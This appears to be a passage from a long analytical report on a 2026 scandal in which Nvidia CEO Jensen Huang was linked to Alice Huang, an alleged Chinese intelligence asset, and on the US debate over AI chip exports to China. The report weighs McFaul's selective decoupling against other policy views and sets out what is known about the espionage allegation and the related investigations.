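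The argument from benefit fails because too many people benefited. Rubio's allies in the cabinet gained an advantage over Lutnick. Democrats got a damaging story about Trump in the last week of a campaign. Supporters of the chip bills got attention they had struggled to get, and Huawei would gain if Congress shut Nvidia out of China. At most a few of these people can have leaked the memo. Investigators can use motive to decide whom to question, but they would still need to know who had access to the document and who spoke to reporters before October 29.

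People's actions after the story broke are also poor evidence of who started the scandal. Anthropic had called for tighter chip controls in February and July, and Moolenaar and Warren had long criticized the sales. They would have pressed the same case whether or not any of them had helped to start the scandal. Huang's defenders also gain from their version of events, since it draws public attention away from Megaspeed and toward the leaker.

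The investigation Sacks wants could identify the leaker and might clear some of the people now under suspicion. It would probably involve demands for journalists' phone records or testimony, which press freedom groups would oppose. Investigators could also finish without learning whether Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence, because they would need to establish only who disclosed the memo, not whether Rubio was right.

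## Michael McFaul's "Goldilocks" strategy between containment and cooperation

Congress still has to decide which chips Chinese companies may buy, regardless of who leaked the memo about Alice Huang. On November 18, as Trump traveled to China, Michael McFaul addressed the broader question of how far the United States should cut its economic ties with China. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (McFaul, 2026), he proposes a course between containment and cooperation, which he calls a "Goldilocks solution."

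The post mentions the scandal in a short introduction, and the rest is an excerpt from *Autocrats vs. Democrats* (McFaul, 2025). The book came out on October 28, 2025, about six weeks before Trump agreed to H200 sales and a year and a day before the Times reported the spy allegation. McFaul therefore did not base his strategy on the scandal, and the excerpt contains no evidence about Alice Huang or Megaspeed. He used the scandal as an occasion to republish the argument, and he asked readers for comments as he revises the book for its paperback edition.

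McFaul directs Stanford's international studies institute, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Meet Our Researchers*. "I'm not a China expert," he says in *My Interview with The Wire China* (McFaul, 2026), though he has spent several summers teaching and doing research at Stanford's center in Beijing. He also says he was always skeptical of the theory that bringing China into international institutions would make it democratic, and he supports trade because of what the United States gains from it.

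McFaul commented on the scandal itself in *November 2026* (McFaul, 2026), a newsletter dated December 1. He was careful to call Alice Huang a businesswoman with "suspected links" to Chinese intelligence, and he thought the alleged diversion of chips was worse than the affair. He criticized Trump for downplaying the matter and for not using his meeting with Xi to address the reports of illegal exports. He also compared Trump's intervention on Huang's behalf to the Soviet Union, where political leaders decided who ran enterprises. Someone could share these complaints about enforcement and about Trump while favoring either strict or loose rules on older chips.

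### The case against cutting all ties

McFaul says some American strategists, including several close to Trump, want a sharp or even complete break with the Chinese economy. He puts the cost at more than $1 trillion in lost sales over a decade, plus lasting damage to American competitiveness. The lost sales would average about $100 billion a year in an economy that produces roughly $30 trillion annually. The affected exporters would suffer badly, but someone who believes that trade is arming a future enemy could reasonably accept those losses.

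McFaul argues that splitting up the semiconductor industry alone would also hurt companies in friendly countries, especially Taiwan. He also does not want to bring home every industry that moved abroad. He thinks reviving textile and plastics production would put Americans into low-wage work and slow the productivity growth that has helped the United States outperform other rich economies.

McFaul also doubts that Washington could manage a full break with China. American leaders could not stop Western Europe from buying Soviet gas during the Cold War, and China trades far more widely than the Soviet Union did. Governments in Africa and Latin America will not turn down cheap Chinese electric cars or Chinese funding for an airport just because Americans warn them about communism, especially if the United States offers no alternative. Trying and failing to isolate China would make Washington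 look weak.

McFaul's most consequential argument is that trade gives China more to lose by invading Taiwan. China needs foreign trade to keep growing, its factories rely on foreign components, and it imports large amounts of fuel on ships that an enemy could intercept in wartime. An invasion would put all of that at risk, whereas the leaders of a self-sufficient China would have less to lose. McFaul does not claim that trade guarantees peace.

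This reasoning is hard to reconcile with his worry about sanctions. He notes that after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the democracies failed to isolate its economy, which is much smaller than China's, and he worries that they could not persuade the world to sanction China effectively over Taiwan. If Xi agrees, he may expect China to keep much of its trade, and the fear of losing it will restrain him less. Some restraint would remain, because fighting around Taiwan would disrupt shipping and chip production even without sanctions.

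But most of these arguments have little bearing on Nvidia. Even if Congress banned all AI chip sales to China, the country would still need imported oil, and developing countries would not have to choose a side.

### Where McFaul would cut

McFaul's alternative is selective decoupling. He argues that the United States should cut ties "where our core security and economic interests are threatened" and keep or even expand them where they advance its economic interests. He would stop, among other things, Chinese exports of fentanyl ingredients to Mexico, study in the United States by Chinese military and intelligence officers, and the transfer of data to China from internet-connected cars. He would also stop technology transfers, investments and research projects that help modernize the Chinese and Russian armed forces.

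McFaul calls it "a worthy objective" to curtail exports of the most sophisticated chips needed to develop AI, and credits the Biden administration with starting to do so. He concedes that the effort led the Communist Party to put more resources into China's own chip industry and triggered Chinese trade restrictions on the United States. He evidently thinks the controls are worth these drawbacks, but he does not estimate in this passage how much they slow China down, so readers cannot tell how serious the drawbacks would have to become to change his mind.

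His advice on open models shows how hard the balance can be. He wants Washington to encourage American companies to develop them because he sees no other way to compete with Chinese AI companies around the world. But he does not want the models to help the Chinese military with targeting or aid the development of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Once an American company publishes an open model, DeepSeek's engineers can download it like anyone else. The government could discourage companies from publishing their most capable models, but it cannot keep China from using the ones they do publish.

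### Four transactions

Selective decoupling is easier to judge when it has to produce a decision about a particular transaction.

| Transaction | Decision under selective decoupling | Whose answer it is |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells Blackwell chips to a Chinese company | Block it | McFaul's in substance, since Blackwell fits his description of the most sophisticated AI chips |
| Nvidia sells H200 chips to an approved Chinese company | Probably block it if the buyer is a leading AI developer; unclear for other buyers | An inference; his wording points both ways |
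| A Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia | Block large rentals for training advanced models; allow ordinary commercial use | An inference from his opposition to helping Chinese breakthroughs in AI |
| American and Chinese scientists do AI research together | Allow some, but not work that helps China's military | McFaul's; how to tell the two apart is left to inference |

The H200 is the hardest of these. It was already more than 18 months behind the cutting edge when Trump approved the sales, according to Triolo's Asia Society essay, *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*. McFaul could allow the sale because the H200 is not among the most sophisticated chips. But he also says that American companies must not assist Chinese breakthroughs in AI, and a large cluster of H200s might do that. He objects in particular to helping DeepSeek, which Triolo lists among the customers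 that could buy the chip. The Biden-era limits that McFaul praises would also have kept the H200 out of China. On balance, his argument seems to count against selling it to China's leading AI companies.

The government's conditions address only some of McFaul's concerns. They forbid military use, require third-party review of the chips before export, and limit China to half the number sold to American customers, Newsday reported in January. They also apply to similar chips, such as AMD's MI325X, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The ban on military use addresses his worry about the Chinese armed forces, if anyone can enforce it, but not his worry about civilian breakthroughs. The cap is also generous, since Chinese companies could import 500,000 H200s if American customers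 bought a million.

For rented chips, McFaul's test depends on what the customer can do with the computing power. A Chinese laboratory that trains an advanced model in Malaysia gets much the same help as one that owns the hardware, so the same restriction should apply. The one real difference is that a data center can cut off a customer, while nobody can recall chips already in Shenzhen. A Chinese retailer renting a few processors for customer service poses little threat, and McFaul's general preference for trade would be a reason to leave it alone. The Commerce Department's November rule similarly covers only large-scale access.

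McFaul thinks some contact between American and Chinese scientists serves the field better than two separate blocs would. A complete break would end a lot of joint work. Some years ago, in the Asia Experts Forum's *Jeffrey Ding on the Current State of US-China Technological Decoupling*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding explained his finding that the two countries worked with each other on AI papers more than with any other country. McFaul makes an exception for military work, but it is harder to apply in AI than in missile design. A published method for recognizing objects in photographs could help a hospital read scans or a drone find a tank.

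### A middle that almost everyone claims

McFaul defines his position mainly by the two extremes it avoids, but hardly anyone in the debate over the Nvidia scandal defends either extreme. The bills before Congress would restrict chips, computing power and chipmaking equipment, but not trade in soybeans or furniture. Even Huang, the best-known opponent of the controls, testified that America should get the most advanced chips first. Therefore, a senator who wants to ban the H200 can claim to favor a middle course, and so can an executive who wants to sell it.

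Supporters of the H200 sales have presented them as a compromise from the start. In December 2025, administration officials considered the deal a middle course between selling China Blackwell chips and selling it no American chips, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. Nvidia said that offering the H200 to vetted customers "strikes a thoughtful balance," DW reported. Trump's officials and McFaul could thus both describe their policies as a middle course and still disagree about whether to approve a shipment.

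Reviewers of the book paid little attention to chips, but some of their criticisms apply here. The Spectator's *New world chaos, old-fashioned debate* found "a touch of the straw man" in McFaul's arguments because he denies that China is an existential threat, when few serious observers believe it is. His rejection of total decoupling has a similar weakness in the chip debate. But he was writing about the whole economic relationship, where some people do want total decoupling, rather than about one company's products.

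The journalist Lily Lynch is much more hostile. In The Ideas Letter's *Cold War Fixations*, she complains that McFaul never defines democracy or autocracy and stretches both words to suit his argument. The phrase "core security and economic interests" can be stretched just as easily, and the decision about the H200 depends on what it means. Lynch's broader charge is that he sorts countries into good and bad as if the Cold War had never ended. That doesn't fit his economic proposals well, since he expects developing countries to reject any division into "blue and red economic blocs" and does not want one himself.

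Other reviewers liked his restraint. Publishers Weekly's review of the book, *Autocrats vs. Democrats*, called his portraits of Russia and China "canny and measured." In CEPA's *Can Democracies Prevail*, the political scientist Walter Clemens approved of McFaul's view that the Chinese "are not 10 feet tall" and that Washington should not copy Beijing's protectionism. Clemens also recounted McFaul's warning that Americans exaggerated Soviet power and overreached as a result. An official who took that warning seriously would hesitate to restrict another product, but might also worry less about losing Chinese customers to Huawei and so see less need to sell the H200.

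### "Small yard, high fence"

The Biden administration had already tried to turn a middle course into rules. Jake Sullivan, its national security adviser, called the policy "small yard, high fence," meaning tight restrictions (the fence) on a small set of technologies (the yard). *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, compares such controls with those of CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its partners tried to deny advanced military technology to the Soviet bloc. Sullivan did not want to repeat the Cold War, when rivals hardly traded. In an October 2024 speech, he said the yard was small and "we're not looking to expand it needlessly," according to Medill on the Hill's *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade, underscores export controls* (2024).

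In *The Tech High Ground*, a Foreign Affairs essay published several months before the scandal, Sullivan (2026) rejects the same extremes as McFaul. He thinks full decoupling would be unwise because trade in farm products and household goods has benefited American families. But he is firmer about chips, writing that relaxing the controls on advanced computing amounts to "voluntarily surrendering" one of the most decisive advantages the United States and its allies have.

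McFaul accepts that the export controls pushed Beijing to invest more in its chip industry, while Sullivan replies that Chinese leaders had already made chips a top national priority and were investing heavily in them. Sullivan is right that Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency came first, but the controls may still have added to it. The two also disagree on tariffs. Sullivan wants them on strategic Chinese goods such as electric vehicles and semiconductors, whereas McFaul would lift most of the barriers Trump has imposed, according to The Spectator.

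People who know the doctrine well describe its goal differently. Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security said the original idea was to stay one to two generations ahead of China, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Emily Kilcrease, senior fellow at CNAS, speaks to USSC*. The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) puts the intended lead at several generations, and Triolo describes it as absolute or as large as possible. Whether to let China buy the H200 would depend on which goal is chosen. If China can buy the chip, it is one generation behind Blackwell, and it will be two generations behind once American companies have Blackwell's successor, Rubin. That gap might satisfy the goal Kilcrease describes, but not the one Triolo describes.

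Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thinks the yard was never small. He says officials included whole supply chains in their idea of national security and never clearly defined "advanced." In October 2022 they set the threshold for logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometers, a measure of how fine the manufacturing process is, although leading manufacturers had already reached 7 and 5. Nvidia redesigned its AI chips to fit the limits, so officials tightened them a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the tighter limits, and in April 2025 the Trump administration required a license for that chip as well.

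Triolo proposes a sliding scale, with limits that rise as the technology improves, and he too calls it a "middle ground." It would allow the H200. He also suggests defining the cutting edge as Rubin or Feynman, a design planned for 2028, which would apparently allow Blackwell as well. If so, his middle ground includes a sale that McFaul's rules out and that Trump has refused to approve.

Sullivan and Triolo also disagree about whether officials can separate civilian buyers from military ones. Sullivan writes that China has no meaningful separation between the two, so civilian breakthroughs pass directly to its national security agencies. Triolo considers China's policy of "military-civil fusion" vague and similar to what other countries do, and sees no evidence that DeepSeek directly supports the Chinese government. If Sullivan is right, vetting customers offers little protection and even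 a sale to an online retailer carries some risk, whereas Triolo's view implies that BIS could safely approve many civilian sales. McFaul wants to stop trade that helps the Chinese military modernize, so he would need to settle this question before deciding who may buy an H200.

### Parekh's case for managed trade

Michael Parekh argued for a looser middle course the day before McFaul's post. In *AI*, an issue of his industry newsletter, Parekh (2026) accuses China hawks of blurring the differences between licensed sales, rentals abroad and smuggling, although only smuggling was illegal. He calls a loophole that two administrations left open "a policy choice, not a crime." The Malaysian data centers that alarmed Washington that month were largely the result of US government decisions.

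Parekh thinks Nvidia has so far given both governments much of what they wanted. The United States got a pledge of up to $500 billion in AI infrastructure at home, a share of the revenue from some chip sales to China, and Chinese developers who still build on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. China got computing power for its developers while Huawei and others worked on alternatives. Parekh wants the two countries to keep "threading the needle" by trading under rules both can accept, despite pressure from hawks on each side.

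Parekh's distinction between legal and illegal routes is useful, particularly for judging Nvidia's conduct, but it doesn't establish what law Congress should pass. He concedes that remote access lets Chinese laboratories train frontier models on American chips, which "arguably undercuts the point of export controls." His remark about two administrations is also a little unfair to Biden's. As he reports, Trump's administration revoked the Biden-era "AI diffusion" rule in May 2025 and took 18 months to introduce the curbs it had promised as a replacement.

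The arrangement he describes may not last either. American supporters of the sales want Chinese developers to stay dependent on Nvidia, whereas Beijing tolerates the dependence only until domestic chips are good enough. Managed trade can satisfy both for a few years but not permanently, and whether it benefits the United States depends on which country uses that time better.

McFaul and Parekh both support continued trade with China. But Parekh treats a sale or rental as acceptable until the government writes a rule against it, while McFaul thinks American companies should not contribute to breakthroughs in Chinese AI, a view that gives officials a reason to write such a rule.

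### Pressure from both sides

Writers who want stronger controls distrust the exceptions that a middle course allows. On November 23, *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, argued that Washington could not claim to want to win the AI race while "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes" for China to exploit. In *Nvidia*, a post for the conservative magazine National Review, Stuttaford (2026) welcomed the planned limits on remote access as "good (and overdue) news" but asked whether Beijing would retaliate. Like McFaul, he accepts tighter limits on advanced chips while acknowledging that China may respond.

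Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, opposes the controls altogether. He argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that they "cannot work without dragging ever-expanding parts of the digital economy" into the system. The Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) cites Chinese experts who similarly said that American officials were stretching the definition of national security. Recent restrictions partly support Mueller's argument. Washington restricted the best chips, then the weaker ones that Nvidia designed to replace them, and now computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

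If he is right, selective decoupling will become less selective each time someone finds a way around it. A government can choose not to close every gap, as the Commerce Department did when it limited its November rule to large-scale access, but that leaves open the kind of gaps Scissors and Wong want closed. McFaul would have to say how much leakage he would accept to keep the list of restricted goods short.

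In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, published in Lawfare three weeks before the scandal, Salib (2026) suggests that the United States threaten to throttle trade to get China to agree to a mutual deal on the pace of AI development. He argues that Beijing will never sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. His approach conflicts with McFaul's when selling a chip threatens core American security interests. McFaul then has a reason to refuse the sale whatever Beijing offers, whereas a negotiator has to be willing to ease the restriction in return for a deal.

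Sullivan admits that there is "no mechanical formula or algorithm" for the right balance and expects some trial and error. That is realistic, but officials still have to approve or reject each H200 export application. McFaul's strategy would help them more if it specified how far behind the newest chips a product must be before China may buy it, and how many China may buy.

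## What is known about the spy allegation

The accusation that Alice Huang was a spy combines five claims, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind: that she and Jensen Huang had a relationship, that US officials suspected her, that Chinese intelligence recruited her, that she obtained secrets, and that she influenced American policy. The relationship and the suspicion are well established. Officials disagree about whether she was recruited. The public evidence that she obtained secrets or influenced policy is little more than the word of unnamed officials.

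### The relationship

According to Inquisitr's *Alice Huang* (2026), Jensen Huang confirmed the relationship to senators under oath on December 3, testifying that he met Alice Huang in 2023 and that their sexual relationship began in the second half of 2024 and ended earlier this year. She has given no public account, and Reuters, CBS News and Newsweek all tried to reach her without success.

News outlets disagree about who revealed the affair. *US intelligence agencies reportedly brief Congress about Alice Huang* (Deutscher, 2026) credits the New York Times story of October 29, while Inquisitr credits a Financial Times report of November 6. The Financial Times probably has the better claim, because the romance was still news on November 7, when *US Intelligence Memo Claims Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Had Romantic Relationship* (Sam) reported it alongside Nvidia's description of the pair's contacts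 as routine business meetings. Huang admitted to an affair on November 8.

Newsweek reported that US officials, briefing congressional staff in November, said her contact with a Ministry of State Security (MSS) officer began no later than spring 2025. If that date and Huang's date for the start of the affair are both right, the affair began months before the earliest contact that officials described. But the officials did not rule out earlier contact, and the start date of the affair rests on Huang's word. Messages and travel records could confirm it.

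### The memo behind the story

US officials suspected Alice Huang, but they disagree about how strong the case against her was. The fullest account is AsiaOne's *US officials divided over Chinese spying allegations following Jensen Huang's return* (2026), a Reuters report based on five unnamed sources. For months, several agencies had circulated reports about her contact with people associated with the MSS. One source said the CIA's reporting dealt mainly with Megaspeed and its suspected diversion of chips, which many officials considered a greater danger than the affair.

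Rubio, who is also Trump's national security adviser, commissioned his classified memo in the spring. According to Political Wire's *Rubio Flagged Nvidia CEO’s Ties to Chinese Spy* (2026), the Times reported on November 8 that the memo warned top officials that Huang was close to "a Chinese spy." Reuters, citing the Times, uses weaker wording, saying the memo indicated that the MSS had recruited her, "potentially as an asset." Lutnick reportedly received a copy, according to Free Press Journal's *Classified US Memo Raises National Security Concerns Over Nvidia CEO*.

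The Washington Post reported on November 13 that Rubio had made the intelligence sound firmer than it was. *Rubio Rewrote Intelligence About Jensen Huang’s Affair* (Anzalone, 2026) cites the Post's source as saying that Rubio based his own brief on CIA reporting but put it in "more assertive terms." Anzalone's summary, that Rubio rewrote a CIA memo, overstates this. Altering an agency's report would be tampering, but a national security adviser may write his own assessment as long as readers can tell his judgments from the agency's.

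On November 24, Klippenstein made the stronger accusation, based on anonymous sources, that US intelligence had never reached the conclusion in Rubio's memo. Raw Story's *Insiders say Rubio 'cooked the books' on spy story* (2026) presents the alleged misrepresentation as a way to win a cabinet feud.

Reuters' account gives less reason to assume deliberate distortion. Its sources said that the FBI, the CIA and Rubio agreed on the underlying facts but disagreed about what those facts meant. Officials never formally debated these differences before Huang lost his job, and the National Security Council, which Trump has cut heavily, held no cabinet-level meeting on the subject. At such a meeting, the CIA could have objected to Rubio's wording, or Rubio could have explained why he thought the agency was too cautious.

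The firmer version of the allegation reached the public first. On October 29, the Times wrote that US officials had found Alice Huang "to be passing intelligence" to China. A week later, the three House chairmen who wrote to Jensen Huang called her "a publicly reported Chinese intelligence asset," as recorded in House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang* (2026). That wording established only that the press had reported the claim. By November 11, Tatlow's *What Kind of ‘Asset’ Was Alice Huang—and What Did China Want?* stated as fact in Newsweek that intelligence officials "have concluded" she was an MSS asset. Much of the apparently independent confirmation may have come from the same memo.

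CNN gave a more doubtful account on November 12. According to a Dutch summary, Nieuws.nl's *CNN* (2026), CNN's sources said the agencies were still trying to determine Alice Huang's relationship with the Chinese government and had no proof that she spied for it. Hindustan Times' *Alice Huang may not be a China spy* (2026) adds that she remained a national security concern either way.

Congress could find out whether Rubio changed the CIA's judgment by comparing the memo with the CIA reports it drew on. That would settle much of the argument about the memo, but not whose judgment was right. Intelligence committee staff asked for a copy of the memo at a classified briefing on November 24, after the briefers left it out.

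### Whether Chinese intelligence recruited her

The word "spy" covers several kinds of relationship. An intelligence officer works for a spy agency. An asset is an outsider who supplies it with information or help, whether for money, out of loyalty or under pressure. Someone can also talk to an intelligence officer, even regularly, without being either. US officials place Alice Huang at different points on this range:

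| Who | Position, as reported in November |
|---|---|
| Rubio's memo | The MSS recruited her, potentially as an asset |
| FBI | The intelligence does not show that she is an officer or an asset |
| CIA | The reporting does not clearly show that she held sensitive national security information or passed it to China, but new evidence may emerge |
| Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence | It is unclear whether she was an asset |

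The CIA attributes her contact with the MSS to Chinese law, which requires citizens to cooperate with intelligence authorities. Some officials reply that the contact itself suggests cooperation, even without proof that she handed anything over.

At a briefing on November 24, representatives of the FBI, the CIA and Clayton's office told congressional staff that they had no evidence that the MSS directed Alice Huang to begin the affair, Deutscher reports. They "did not dispute" that she had gathered information for China. But they said they still did not fully understand her role, according to Political Wire's *Officials Brief Congressional Staff on Nvidia Affair* (2026). CBS News' *Chinese intel may have surveilled Alice Huang amid affair with Nvidia CEO* adds that the MSS may have been watching her, and that it sought information from her after the affair began.

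That suggests the MSS may have noticed an existing relationship and approached a Chinese citizen who was poorly placed to refuse, rather than planting a lover in a honey trap, as many people imagined in early November. She might then have informed willingly or reluctantly, or told her contact as little as she could. Which of these happened would greatly affect how much blame she deserves, but would matter less to how worried Washington should be.

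The briefers also described Kang Wei, a businessman believed to be Alice Huang's husband, as a Chinese intelligence asset who was often in touch with the MSS. They called him a "more significant" figure than she is, as Raw Story's *Secret briefing reveals 'more significant figure' in Trump ally's spy scandal* (2026) also reports. The Wall Street Journal found that Kang had known Jensen Huang for more than a decade. If the briefers are right, Chinese intelligence may have had a way to reach Nvidia's chief executive other than through the affair. But this claim is public only through unnamed people's accounts of a classified briefing, so it deserves the same caution as the claims about Alice Huang.

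### Ratcliffe's remarks and the "de facto spy"

John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, discussed the case publicly on December 5. The Times reported that he "broadly confirmed" Alice Huang's ties to Chinese intelligence, according to Political Wire's *CIA Director Confirms Alice Huang’s Chinese Spy Ties* (2026), but his actual words were vaguer. When the Fox News anchor Bret Baier asked whether she had been in contact with China's biggest spy agency, Ratcliffe said he wanted to be careful and did not want to give a classified answer. He then said that Chinese nationals in business must share information with their country's intelligence services, and that in tracking this the CIA "became aware of this, and it's a concern." UnPresidented's *CIA director throws entire Trump administration under the bus over Nvidia scandal* (2026) quotes the exchange at length, though its headline goes far beyond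 what Ratcliffe said.

The next day Jim Geraghty of National Review argued that the remaining doubts were a quibble over words. Geraghty (2026), in *Enough With the Implausible ‘Alice Huang Might Not Be a Spy’ Spin*, criticized the officials who kept saying that she might not be a spy. If she was reporting to Beijing, he wrote, she was "a de facto spy," according to Davis (2026), in *Trump spy chief's truth bomb reveals 'de facto' scandal is too big*. Geraghty is right that formal training or membership in the MSS would make little difference to the damage. But his conclusion depends on whether she was reporting to Beijing, and a legal duty to answer questions is not evidence that she answered them or had anything useful to tell. If the duty alone made someone a spy, every Chinese executive who deals with an American company would be one.

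Geraghty also argued that Ratcliffe would not have briefed the "Gang of Eight," the senior lawmakers who receive the most sensitive intelligence, unless the agencies had found a serious threat. That is possible, but Reuters' sources said the administration had not shared the intelligence reports with Congress, so Ratcliffe may instead have given the briefing because lawmakers had read about the case in the newspapers.

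Evidence that Alice Huang was recruited would probably be a payment, an instruction from an MSS officer, or a message in which she reported back. If the National Security Agency intercepted such a message, officials could show it to the intelligence committees without publishing it. Huang could also explain herself, but in November Bloomberg placed her in Beijing, with the knowledge of China's security officials. Newsweek quoted Dennis Wilder, who used to be the National Security Council's China director, as saying that the Chinese authorities were keeping her "incommunicado." They could be doing so to protect an agent or to silence an embarrassing witness.

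### What Blanche, Trump and Vance said

After speaking with Attorney General Todd Blanche in November, Trump and Vance both said that Jensen Huang had not threatened national security. Whether Alice Huang was a spy is a separate question, and the administration has said only that it does not know.

Blanche told reporters on November 12 that the Justice Department had not concluded that Alice Huang was a spy (Reuters, *US Justice Department has not concluded Alice Huang was Chinese spy*, 2026). He added that "of course" the FBI was investigating the reports (The Jerusalem Post, *US Justice Department hasn't concluded Alice Huang was Chinese spy*). Trump told reporters that nobody had determined whether she was a spy. Vance's reported statement was only about Jensen Huang.

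Blanche held to this position on December 6, telling CBS, "I don't even know that she is a spy," and complaining that many of the inquiries assume she is. He said he had no evidence that Jensen Huang was a security risk (Political Wire, *Blanche Says No Evidence Nvidia CEO Was Security Risk*, 2026) and "absolutely" none that Huang or Nvidia had committed a crime (ABC News, *Blanche*, 2026).

Blanche's caution about Alice Huang is appropriate for a prosecutor, who has to think about what he could prove to a jury. Intelligence agencies warn policymakers on much weaker evidence, so his "not concluded" and Rubio's memo could both be honest descriptions of the same intelligence.

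His confidence about Jensen Huang is harder to explain. If officials do not know whether she worked for the MSS, they cannot easily know how much harm the relationship did. They might still have judged that nothing important reached Beijing, whatever her role, and the Journal's account of the November briefing suggests that some of them did. The administration would be more convincing on this point if it explained how it reached that judgment.

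### What Singapore investigated

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said on November 12 that Alice Huang "was not investigated for espionage" (*Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*, 2026). Police and customs officers had opened a case in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases. They investigated her because she was then Megaspeed's chief executive, its chairperson and one of the people who controlled it.

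Reports that Singapore detained her probably refer to a police interview and the impounding of her passport. On June 24, 2025, BIS officials checked on Megaspeed's chips with her present, and Singapore police interviewed her the same day. US agencies later confirmed the check and an interview with her, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). Because she did not live in Singapore, the police impounded her passport to keep her available. They returned it on February 26, 2026, and she left that day. The ministry mentions no arrest, but a person without a passport for eight months could reasonably be called stuck, and someone who heard about it secondhand might well describe it as detention.

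The police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offense over the declarations. But they concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed, so they issued a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. *Alice Huang barred from Singapore and Taiwan after Nvidia scandal* (Stan, 2026) reports that Taiwan has barred her too.

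Both sides in the US debate can misuse this record. Singapore's police never examined whether she was a spy, so they did not clear her of spying. She misled them about her job, which makes her a less credible witness on Megaspeed, but an executive facing a customs investigation has reasons to do that unrelated to Chinese intelligence. Singapore says it learned of Washington's interest in her only on the day of the check, which suggests that the US agencies had shared little of what they suspected.

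### Whether she obtained secrets

Alice Huang had opportunities to obtain secrets. Jensen Huang told the Senate that he never gave her sensitive company data, but he acknowledged leaving his devices with her. Davis says that these were his phone and laptop, and that he left her alone with them. Two days before his statement to the Senate, Jensen Huang told House investigators that he did not believe she ever had unmonitored access to his devices. His two answers are hard to reconcile unless he meant that the devices were locked, or that Nvidia's security software would have recorded any attempt to use them.

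Investigators could test this by examining the devices, if he still has them. Logs may show when someone unlocked a laptop, copied files or installed software. Finding nothing would be reassuring, but it would not rule out that she read a screen, photographed a document or listened to a call.

Government secrets may have been at risk as well as Nvidia's. CNN reported that the Energy Department gave Huang a high-level security clearance in 2019, with access to classified information about nuclear programs, and that the government recently revoked it for reasons that remain unclear. Federal rules generally require people with clearances to report intimate relationships with foreign nationals. Huang testified that his lawyers had told him he did not have to disclose this relationship. Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, replied, "Maybe your attorneys need to look at the law." The clearance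 makes the allegation more serious, but it does not show that he kept classified material where Alice Huang could reach it.

Claims about what she passed on have weakened since October. The Times first reported that she was passing intelligence to China. By late November, the Journal reported that officials did not think she had passed any "intelligence of significance," and that the CIA could not clearly show that she had sensitive national security information. The two accounts may be compatible, since Beijing would be interested in what Huang expected Trump to do about chip exports, or his mood after a phone call, even though neither is a trade secret or a classified document.

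Nvidia's board has not published any findings that would let outsiders check whether secrets leaked.

### Whether she influenced American policy

Tatlow made one of the boldest versions of this claim on November 11. She argued that an MSS asset "may have been just one or two steps away" from Trump, noted that the administration had relaxed its chip controls during the previous year, and wrote that the MSS seemed to have achieved "a massive intelligence coup." The timing does not rule this out. According to Huang, the affair was under way when Trump agreed to H200 sales in December 2025. The woman's reported contact with the MSS was also under way by then, and she could have communicated by phone even though Singapore still had her passport.

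Nobody has published evidence that the MSS asked her to promote chip sales or that she promoted them, and Huang denies that she ever asked him to lobby. In Deutscher's account of the November briefing, US officials do not claim that China used her to shape policy. An intelligence service might have wanted her only to listen, since Huang already favored the sales.

Her messages with Huang would be the best place to look for such a request, but its absence would prove little if either of them had deleted messages.

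### The investigations

On December 6, CBS News' *DOJ investigating Alice Huang for potential foreign agent violations, sources say* reported that the FBI was examining whether Huang had broken either of two laws. The Foreign Agents Registration Act generally requires people who do political or similar work in the United States for foreign interests to register with the government. Section 951 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to act in the country as a foreign government's agent without notifying the attorney general. Sources told CBS that this inquiry is separate from the existing one into chip exports, but CBS could not establish the new inquiry's scope.

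| Inquiry | Question | Status as of December 6 |
|---|---|---|
| FBI and Justice Department, foreign agent laws | Did Alice Huang act for China in the United States without registering or giving notice? | Under way, according to CBS News' sources; she has not been charged |
| Justice Department, export controls | Did Megaspeed divert restricted chips? | Under way; Blanche says he has no evidence to charge anyone at Nvidia |
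| Nvidia's independent directors | Did foreign intelligence target Jensen Huang, and did the company lose secrets? | Under way; no date announced for the findings |
| Singapore police | Did Megaspeed and others make false declarations? | Closed for Alice Huang in February; still open for Megaspeed and six other people when Singapore reported in November |
| Congress | What did Huang and the administration know? | More hearings likely; Elizabeth Warren may consider a criminal referral over Huang's testimony |

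The foreign agent inquiry could help show whether China recruited her. To convict her under Section 951, prosecutors would have to show that she agreed to act under a foreign government's direction or control, but not that she stole anything. A conviction would therefore support the claim that she worked for China without proving the claim about secrets.

The absence of a charge would also not show that she is innocent. Both laws concern conduct inside the United States, and several of the known meetings between the two took place in Asia, including the Taipei dinner in May 2025 and the night in Shanghai. If she reported to the MSS only from abroad, prosecutors might have no case under either law, however much she told it. A trial is unlikely while she remains in China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, but prosecutors could still publish an indictment listing specific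 acts and dates that others could check.

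## How American chips reached Chinese companies

Little is public about what Alice Huang may have told Chinese intelligence, but the routes by which Chinese companies gained access to advanced American chips are better documented. Invoices, customs records, serial numbers, criminal cases and government statements show three routes. Smugglers diverted hardware to China through other countries, Chinese companies rented hardware in data centers abroad, and Nvidia sold chips to China with the US government's permission. US investigators suspect Megaspeed of diversion, while the company's own records mostly show a rental business.

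### Diversion through intermediaries

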